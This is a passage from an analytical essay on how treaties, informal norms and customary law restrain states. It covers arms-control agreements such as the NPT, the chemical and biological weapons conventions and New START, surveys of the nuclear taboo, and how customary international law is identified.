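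Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that treaties' effects were much smaller when researchers measured them from ratification, and disappeared when they measured from entry into force. He thinks treaties work mainly through the attention and social pressure that surround their negotiation. He may be right, but early compliance could also explain the pattern. If a government scraps its weapons soon after signing, a study that starts when the treaty takes effect will miss the change.

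Treaties negotiated by small groups seemed to do better than those with hundreds of parties. Small groups also do better in Barrett's model, although Poirier points out that they may simply be more like-minded.

### When good compliance means little

States can comply perfectly with a treaty that changes nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt her district's orchestras, which now rehearse 75% less. She attends fifteen of their concerts and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, so she can't draw any conclusion without knowing how hard the pieces were.

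States also choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break, so the treaties that exist are mostly ones that states find easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get larger, this gain grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. If they cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. If they cut tariffs by more than about 37%, even the threat of permanent retaliation is not enough.

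If enforcement were unimportant, there should be many arms treaties that lack it but are still deep, meaning that they require states to restrain themselves much more than they otherwise would. Downs and colleagues looked at the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945 and found that most were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II, its successor, required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The limits closely matched what both sides were already planning.

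The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain this way. START, signed in 1991, cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and it had no penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system that would have kept building the weapons had disappeared, so the treaty may have required less change than it seems. That reply fits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles less well, because the Soviet Union signed it four years before collapsing. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under mutual inspection. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a prohibited missile.

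The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an ambitious attempt to limit warships, but states often broke it. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were close to 36,000 tons each, above the limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret. (Downs and colleagues also mention the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan had left the treaty before construction began.) The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

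As Coe and Vaynman argued, navies could count one another's large ships without sending inspectors. A ship's tonnage was harder to determine, and much of the cheating involved tonnage. States therefore limited the number of ships they built more successfully than the ships' size.

Trade is the main area where Downs and colleagues find treaties getting steadily deeper, and enforcement grew along with them. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the accused country could block a ruling against it, and members used authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects. Countries can also answer a tariff with a tariff whether or not a treaty has a clause about it, which may explain Hoffman's finding that trade treaties work with or without enforcement mechanisms.

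### Nuclear non-proliferation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

By 2021, more than fifty years after the treaty took effect, North Korea was the only country to have withdrawn. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, adds that no country had succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. This impressive record is subject to the selection problem, because most members had neither the means nor much wish to build a bomb.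 If those had been the only countries to join, members would have had a far better record than non-members even if the treaty did nothing.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used statistical adjustments to compare members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members that were similarly inclined to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself had some effect.

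CSIS describes two mechanisms that might explain this, both drawn from Fuhrmann and Lupu. First, inspections and reporting reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier and lets a government hold back without having to assume the worst of its neighbours. Second, in domestic politics, ratification gives officials who oppose a weapons programme a formal commitment to point to.

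There are reasons to doubt the estimate. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports on 13 quantitative studies with varying results and considers whether statistics can measure the treaty's effect at all. Few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two could change the result. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, which leaves few outsiders to compare with members. A government's secret intentions may also affect both whether it joins and whether it seeks a bomb, and no statistical adjustment can fully account for those intentions.

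Comparing members with outsiders could also understate the treaty's effect if the treaty restrains outsiders too, for example by making sensitive equipment harder for anyone to buy. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's failures are easier to identify than its successes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all acquired nuclear weapons, so the treaty failed to bring in the states most tempted to build them. North Korea joined, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Detection therefore worked reasonably well, but the other members could not agree on a response that would change North Korea's course. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events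 have endangered its supreme interests, and it does not require a departing state to return the nuclear technology it acquired as a member.

Responding to proliferation has since become harder. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, reports that Russia and China now obstruct the sanctions against proliferators that they once supported. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

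The Hague think tank HCSS (2025) makes the more basic complaint that the treaty regime rewards states that acquire nuclear weapons and endangers those that don't. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, and Russia later invaded. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, and its government fell in 2011 after NATO intervened. Iran stayed in the treaty, and Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025. North Korea has not been attacked since it left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

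The four cases differ more than this suggests. Ukraine never had full operational control of the weapons it gave up, Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power reactors needed, and North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb. But a government deciding whether to stay non-nuclear may overlook these differences. In terms of the N-state game, each case makes restraint look less attractive, and the treaty offers members little to offset that.

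### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Together, Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned how big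 the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention was in detecting violations. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets about biodefence and commercial research. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. It is especially difficult for biological weapons because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look very much like one that makes weapons.

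The convention also fits the pattern Downs and colleagues would expect. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, so it gave up little by joining. The Soviet Union would have had to give up a great deal, and it cheated. Even so, nearly every country has joined, and no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons. Soviet leaders worked hard to hide their programme, which suggests they thought it was worth appearing to respect the ban. Because a state cannot deter anyone with weapons it denies having, the secrecy must have made the Soviet weapons less useful as a deterrent.

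Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check declared stockpiles and visit chemical plants. In 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last that any member had declared. By then members had eliminated more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. This looks like deep cooperation, although Russia and the United States had wanted to get rid of much of their ageing stock anyway.

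Syria's case shows the limits of inspections without an effective response to violations. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to strike. Within weeks, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between Russia and the United States, and it later handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and in April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun.

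A joint team from the UN and the inspectors' organisation found the Syrian government responsible for that attack. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. The United States had responded to the attack by firing missiles at a Syrian airbase in 2017, and it struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after another chemical attack. Thompson's theory would roughly predict these strikes, since powerful states were enforcing a rule against a weak violator. But none of the three governments wanted a wider war, and the strikes did not make Syria give up what it had kept.

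The Syrian government hid part of its arsenal, so detection was incomplete, but the response was weaker still. Within months, those who had to respond knew what had happened at Khan Shaykhun. The treaty still removed most of the declared arsenal during a civil war, keeping it from both the government and the armed groups that might have captured it. But even this required a threat of force that the treaty could not provide.

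*Our WMD treaties are working* argues that the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have curbed both the spread and the use of these weapons, some more than others. This seems fair, especially for chemical weapons. Few states have used them since 1997, and the stockpiles that could have supplied a large war are gone. The biological convention is harder to judge by the same standard, because biological weapons were rarely used even before it existed.

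### When members leave

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, took effect in 1999. More than 160 states joined, and members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Exports almost stopped, even from many countries that had not joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the treaty mostly bound states that did not expect to fight a large land war.

That expectation changed for the states that border Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left the treaty in December. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. They argued that they should not deny themselves a weapon that Russia was free to use against them.

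All five followed the convention's rules for withdrawal. A state may leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it must wait until the conflict ends. Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. Several members objected that the treaty does not permit this.

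The treaty had a participation problem before any state left it. Russia had never promised to give up landmines, so its neighbours were restraining themselves unilaterally against the one country they feared. They could accept this while they thought war was unlikely. The case also shows that a treaty under which states destroy their weapons can restrain them for a while after they leave. All five had destroyed their stockpiles (Finland had about a million mines), so they had to start again, which takes time and money.

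New START needed only two states to join, the United States and Russia, and both did. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. Each could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and together they conducted more than 300 before inspections stopped at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020.

Inspections under New START never resumed. The United States declared in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing them, and in February Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to stay within the limits on warheads and delivery vehicles. The United States stopped sharing data in return. For the treaty's last three years, the limits remained, but each side had to check the other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence. Satellites can be used to count missile silos and submarines,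 but not the warheads on each missile.

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. It expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump wanted a broader arrangement that included China, whose arsenal is growing quickly.

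In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the nuclear policy specialists Lewis and Stein discuss a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a successor to New START. There was little agreement about what it should contain. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), cited a source who said that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything further.

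By October the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of any legal limits extremely dangerous. He also said future talks would have to take account of the British and French arsenals. France had meanwhile announced it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

Every proposal to bring in another state makes a deal harder to reach, as Barrett's model would suggest. The model leaves out another reason for China to refuse, which is that its arsenal is much smaller. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China says the other two should make large cuts before it accepts any limits. If all three froze their arsenals, China would be promising to stay far behind.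 The United States may not want to stay within limits designed for one rival when it now has to deter two.

New START's weak point was its exit, which took the unusual form of an expiry date known five years in advance. While it lasted, the treaty gave each side a great deal of information about the other's forces and probably kept both from loading extra warheads onto missiles that had room for them. How much it restrained them should become clearer with time. If neither side builds up now that it is free to, Downs and colleagues would say the limits had been shallow, but cost and slow production could also hold both sides back for years.

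Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. Their declaration, published in The National's *'Nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026), repeats the principle that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one, and promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

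## How do informal norms restrain states?

No country with nuclear weapons has joined a treaty that bans their use outright, yet nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Many scholars attribute this at least partly to an unwritten norm against their use. They disagree about how much the norm has contributed and whether it would survive a war in which using nuclear weapons looked worthwhile.

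### How a norm works

At its simplest, a norm marks a limit. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies who cannot negotiate may still settle on a limit if it is so obvious that each expects the other to notice it. He called such a limit a focal point and gave poison gas as one example. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussion, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. The smallest nuclear weapons do less damage than a large conventional air raid, but once one has been used, there is no equally obvious place to stop.

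A clear line also makes a breach easy to recognise, so other governments and voters can punish the offender politically. More governments are willing to condemn an offender than to impose sanctions, because condemnation is much easier. But it may not hurt enough to restrain a government, especially one that already expects hostility and may have little left to lose.

Officials may eventually internalise a norm so fully that they hardly consider breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point out that few people still discuss whether women should vote or whether medical staff should have immunity in war. A government that has internalised a norm needs no inspectors or threats to keep to it. This kind of restraint is also the hardest to observe, because minutes don't record options that nobody raised.

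Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish a norm from mere habit by looking for justifications. The United States, for example, gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against them. They deliberately keep such evidence separate from behaviour, since states may also refrain from something because they have no use for it.

### How norms spread

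Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, a "cascade" of wide acceptance, and internalisation. Norms start with people who campaign for them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found what became the Red Cross after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Campaigners usually need an organisation to work through and some governments to take up the cause.

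If enough governments accept a norm, it reaches a tipping point, after which others join mainly because so many already have. Their leaders want to conform, to look legitimate abroad and to think well of themselves. The studies that Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, none of them without strong pressure from campaigners at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no such pressure. Support for a landmine ban reached 60 states in May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the Ottawa Convention by the end of the year.

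The one-third figure is a rough pattern from a few successful campaigns, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a good theory of why or when norms reach a tipping point. They add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, so France and Britain, which produced landmines, counted for more than a country that had never made or used them.

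More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, so their support for the norm against using them restrains nobody directly, though it may make using them politically harder for the nine countries that have them. States can also stop supporting a widely accepted norm, as some did when they left the landmine convention.

### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

In the 1950s, many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, quotes Lieutenant General James Gavin, who predicted in 1958 that they would become conventional because of their cost, their effectiveness against enemy weapons and their ease of handling. President Eisenhower even authorised some commanders to use them in an emergency if they could not reach him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to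 Break It?*

Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a March 1953 meeting that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Both men saw the taboo as an obstacle, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test is good evidence that a norm was already forming.

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the belief that first use is wrong, not the record of non-use, which might have other causes. She calls it a taboo because people associate violating it with terrible and unpredictable consequences, and because it covers every nuclear weapon, however small.

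The usual alternative explanation is deterrence, in which states refrain from using nuclear weapons because they fear retaliation. This explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union well once both had large arsenals, but it works less well for wars against countries that could not retaliate in kind, such as Britain's war with Argentina in 1982 or the American war with Iraq in 1991. Tannenwald concludes in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that the deterrence explanation is either wrong or incomplete, though she allows that luck also played a part.

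In some of these wars, nuclear weapons may not have been very useful. In 1967, scientists advising the Pentagon studied their possible use in Vietnam. They found few suitable targets and warned that American bases would be extremely vulnerable if the other side obtained nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union or China. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States was winning easily without them.

The United States resisted the nuclear taboo for years, which Tannenwald cites as evidence that the taboo doesn't just reflect the interests of powerful states. The pressure came from a worldwide protest movement, non-nuclear states and the United Nations. A nuclear stalemate between the superpowers also helped later, but she dates that to the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared.

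This account is convincing about where the norm came from, but less so about how much it restrains a president who badly wants to use the weapon. Private conversations are probably the best evidence of that restraint, and they are mixed. In April 1972, Richard Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use a nuclear bomb than the options they had been discussing for Vietnam. The norm clearly did not stop Nixon from thinking of it, but Kissinger immediately said it would be too much, without offering a military reason.

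Officials' motives are hard to separate even with good records. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog note in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* that officials may present moral reluctance as strategy, because military culture distrusts emotional decisions. Officials may also use moral language for a decision they made on other grounds.

In Barrett's account, as AI Impacts summarises it, a state weighs what it would gain by using a nuclear weapon against the damage to its reputation and the risk of ending the taboo. The taboo can therefore restrain states even if nobody finds nuclear use unthinkable. Suppose use would do a state 5 units of harm through lost reputation, and there is a 20% chance that it would end the taboo, which would do the state another 50 units of harm. The expected loss is 15 units, so the state holds back if it would gain less than that.

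This restraint depends on circumstances. A government about to lose a war might gain far more than 15. The taboo also holds partly because states expect it to last. A government that thinks the taboo is about to collapse anyway would lose little more than the 5 in reputation, because its own use would hardly change what happens next.

The two accounts make different predictions. If leaders or voters regard nuclear use as unthinkable, their support for it should hardly depend on how much they would gain. If they are calculating, their support should rise with the gain.

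### The survey experiments

Researchers have tested the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons by varying the numbers in an imaginary crisis. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about attacking an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. In the scenario, a nuclear strike and a conventional strike would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about 51% did. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons.

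Sagan and Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), then modelled a survey scenario on the American decision to bomb Japan. In it, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran and can either press on to Tehran, losing 20,000 soldiers, or deliberately kill civilians in the city of Mashhad to shock the government into surrendering. The polling company YouGov ran the survey and varied the attack, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The figure for the largest attack comes from Washington Monthly.

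| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents preferring it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | Almost half |

The first two rows have the same number of deaths, so the difference between them, about 11 percentage points, measures the aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Multiplying the deaths by twenty reduced support by less than that. Many people who preferred the invasion would also have accepted the bombing, and 59% said they would approve of the strike that killed 2 million. When the researchers offered a diplomatic deal, about 40% of respondents chose it and about 40% chose the nuclear strike, War on the Rocks reported.

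*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a later version of the experiment, which surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024 and varied how many American soldiers the strike would save. When the scenario gave no figure for troop losses, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike killing 100,000 Iranians to continuing the war. When it put the losses at 40,000, half preferred the strike. Support for a strike killing 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. These results are roughly what Barrett's account would predict, and they are hard to reconcile with a taboo that most people regard as absolute.

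The reasons people gave also fit Barrett's account. Some opponents of a strike expected the two costs he describes, that it would turn the world against the United States and encourage other countries to use their own weapons. Others objected because killing civilians is wrong, so the norm seems to work for some of the public without any calculation of costs.

The answers depend a good deal on how researchers phrase the question. In *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (2025), the political scientist Charli Carpenter describes repeating Sagan and Valentino's survey with Alex Montgomery. Support dropped sharply when they changed the format slightly, and especially when they prompted people to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. Lawyers and foreign governments would raise the same points in a real crisis, so such prompts are not merely a way of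 getting the desired answer.

Support for using nuclear weapons also depends on which options people are offered. In the 2024 survey, 27.6% of those offered only the nuclear strike killing 2 million people preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers added a strike killing 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. One respondent described the smaller strike as a kind of bargain.

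*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that Americans' views on using nuclear weapons are similar to those of people in Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with Americans and the French about equal. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority would support nuclear use if it worked better than the alternatives, but support fell as civilian deaths rose.

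Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023, including many where researchers had rarely asked about nuclear weapons. They scored each person on support for deterrence, such as nuclear retaliation for an attack on an ally, and on support for disarmament, such as a treaty banning the weapons. In every country, most people held some views of both kinds. The pattern persisted among respondents with graduate degrees and those who worked on policy, which suggests that confusion may not explain it. A person can consistently want a world without nuclear weapons and still want protection until it arrives.

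Experiments in the United States and India by Schwartz (2024) suggest that a state that used nuclear weapons might lose less standing among its friends than Barrett assumes. According to a summary in Lawfare, people were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used the weapon than when their own government did, and between 37% and 54% approved of foreign use. By contrast, a 1950 American policy paper that Schwartz quotes expected that Americans would probably support their own government in a nuclear war but that people in allied countries would be more doubtful. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, though, and Sukin and colleagues note that Schwartz found Americans much less tolerant of nuclear use by an adversary.

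### What the surveys reveal about leaders

Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons in a war, according to Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. The surveys support this fairly well, but they don't show that a president would want to use nuclear weapons or that advisers would recommend it.

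Respondents also have a much easier decision than a leader would. The researchers tell them how many people will die and that the strike will hasten the end of the war, and no other nuclear power threatens to respond. A real president would have none of these guarantees, and would also have to consider allies and the precedent for later wars. The scenarios leave out much of what makes nuclear use unattractive in Barrett's account. The responses can show that many people do not treat the norm as absolute, but not how often leaders would break it.

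Research cited by Sukin and colleagues shows that leaders respond to public opinion to some extent, so weak public opposition removes one possible restraint. Officers might also restrain leaders by refusing orders. In a 2024 survey by Carpenter's laboratory, only about half of Americans with military training said they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, and over a third said they would refuse. People may overestimate their own readiness to disobey, but a president who expects resignations and refusals still has one more reason not to order a strike.

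The war in Ukraine has been a more realistic test of the norm against nuclear use than any survey. Vladimir Putin repeatedly hinted at using nuclear weapons in 2022, when his army was losing ground. Xi Jinping publicly opposed their use or threatened use, and the G20 countries, including Russia, called both inadmissible. CIA director William Burns said that Chinese and Indian objections had affected Russian thinking. But the United States had also warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and it was unclear what a nuclear strike would achieve on a long and thinly held front. Russia therefore had normative, deterrent and military reasons for restraint, and its restraint does not show which mattered most.

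### Anti-satellite missile tests

Governments have tried to start a similar norm in space. A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that may stay in orbit for years and hit other countries' satellites. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed their own satellites with missiles. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. After Russia's test in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft.

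In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to do the same. More than 35 had made the pledge by 2024. The UN General Assembly voted for a moratorium in December 2022, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

The pledge has not reached a tipping point by Finnemore and Sikkink's measure. About a fifth of the world's states have made the pledge, including only one of the four that have destroyed satellites, the United States. The vote shows wider approval, but voting for a non-binding resolution commits a government to very little.

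No state destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the United States pledged not to conduct such tests. This is weak evidence that the norm works, because no state did so between 2008 and 2019 either, when there was no pledge. The United States also gave up little, because it had already shown that its missiles worked and it has more satellites to lose than any other state.

Russia and China object that the pledge leaves countries free to develop and deploy the same missiles. They have a point, since a state can test them by aiming to miss or by hitting a target that isn't in orbit. But a narrower promise is easier to check. Several countries track debris, so everyone would soon know about a destructive test, while a ban on the missiles themselves would raise the inspection problems that Coe and Vaynman describe.

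### Restraint among scientists

Some norms restrain states only indirectly, by binding the members of a profession. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

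In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year, and laboratories that ignored them could lose their federal funding. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

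The scientists had several advantages that rival states lack. Their field was small, they depended on the same journals and funding agencies, and they were only postponing work they expected to do later. The norm did not restrain secret military research. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants can inherit, has been harder to restrain. The organisers of an international summit declared in 2015 that using it to create children would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later.

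Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, He's university dismissed him, and investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

He Jiankui's breach did not destroy the norm against creating gene-edited babies, and the reaction probably strengthened it for a while. A single violation therefore need not end a norm. But although the norm led to the outrage, He went to prison because he was one scientist facing a powerful state with courts and police. No one could have imposed a comparable punishment on China if its government had backed the project.

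The case also shows how easily a breach can go unnoticed. Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning, and some tried to talk him out of it, but none made it public. The world found out because a journalist discovered the trial's registration and because He wanted recognition, but someone who wanted only the result could have kept quiet.

### Secrecy, vagueness and erosion

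Informal norms normally come without inspectors, and governments have no duty to answer questions about whether they comply. States therefore rely on their own intelligence services, journalists, defectors and leakers to detect violations. Non-use of nuclear weapons is an unusually good subject for a norm because nobody could hide a nuclear attack on a city, while most preparations for war are easier to conceal.

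Unwritten rules also leave room for argument about what they cover. The nuclear taboo Tannenwald describes applies to first use, but states still test missiles, threaten one another and plan nuclear strikes. She traces much of the taboo's moral force to the belief that it is wrong to kill innocent people and cause excessive destruction. A small nuclear weapon used against warships at sea might kill no civilians, and she accepts that such an attack would not necessarily violate the laws of war, but it would still cross the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Other governments would have to decide for themselves whether to treat it as the end of the taboo or as an exception, since no court or committee has that job.

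Exceptions can gradually weaken a norm without anyone openly rejecting it. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to research editing human embryos. Both said they would put safety first, and the 2015 statement had allowed for eventual use once the method was safe and the public broadly agreed. But it did not specify how safe the method had to be, or who would decide whether the public had agreed.

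## How does a practice become customary law, and does the law change what states do?

Customary law can bind states that have signed nothing, so it may avoid the participation problem that limits treaties. But it is often hard to establish that a customary rule exists, and scholars disagree about whether custom restrains states or just describes what they would have done anyway.

### The two elements

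The standard guide to identifying custom is a set of 16 conclusions that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2018. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) contains the text, and the Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) explains how to apply them.

The commission asks for separate evidence of a rule's two elements, general practice and *opinio juris* (acceptance of the practice as law). Practice alone may be only habit, as when governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state without thinking the law requires it. If states believe something is law but do not act on it, the belief is only an aspiration.

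State practice includes what states say as well as what they do, so diplomatic protests, laws and court decisions all count. Secret restraint cannot help create a rule, because other states have to know about the practice. The conduct of companies and private individuals does not count, though governments' reactions to it may.

A state's decision not to act can count as practice, but only if it is deliberate. A state that has never tested an anti-satellite missile because it has none adds little to a custom against testing them. If the supposed rule is a prohibition, the only evidence may be that no state has done what it forbids. Whether that restraint supports a customary rule then usually depends on why states held back.

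The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though not universal. In 1951 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found no general rule that a state could claim a bay as its own only if the mouth was no more than ten miles wide, because some states used other limits. No minimum period is necessary. For example, states came to accept satellites passing over their territory within a few years of the first launch. But the International Law Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom", in which a UN resolution creates a rule by itself.

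A few breaches do not necessarily stop a rule from forming. A state that denies breaking a rule, or argues that an exception covers its conduct, helps confirm that the rule exists. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union supported the ban on biological weapons when it denied having them, even though it was violating the ban in its laboratories.

Lawyers look at public statements, official legal opinions and votes on resolutions to find out whether states accept a practice as law. Silence can also be evidence if a state knew about a practice that affected it and had time to object. Behaviour that goes against a state's interests is better evidence than behaviour that suits it, since the state is less likely to have had another reason for it. Compliance with a treaty is weak evidence of custom, because the treaty may be the members' only reason for complying. If nearly every state has joined, the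 best evidence of a matching custom is how the few remaining states behave.

### Special interests and objections

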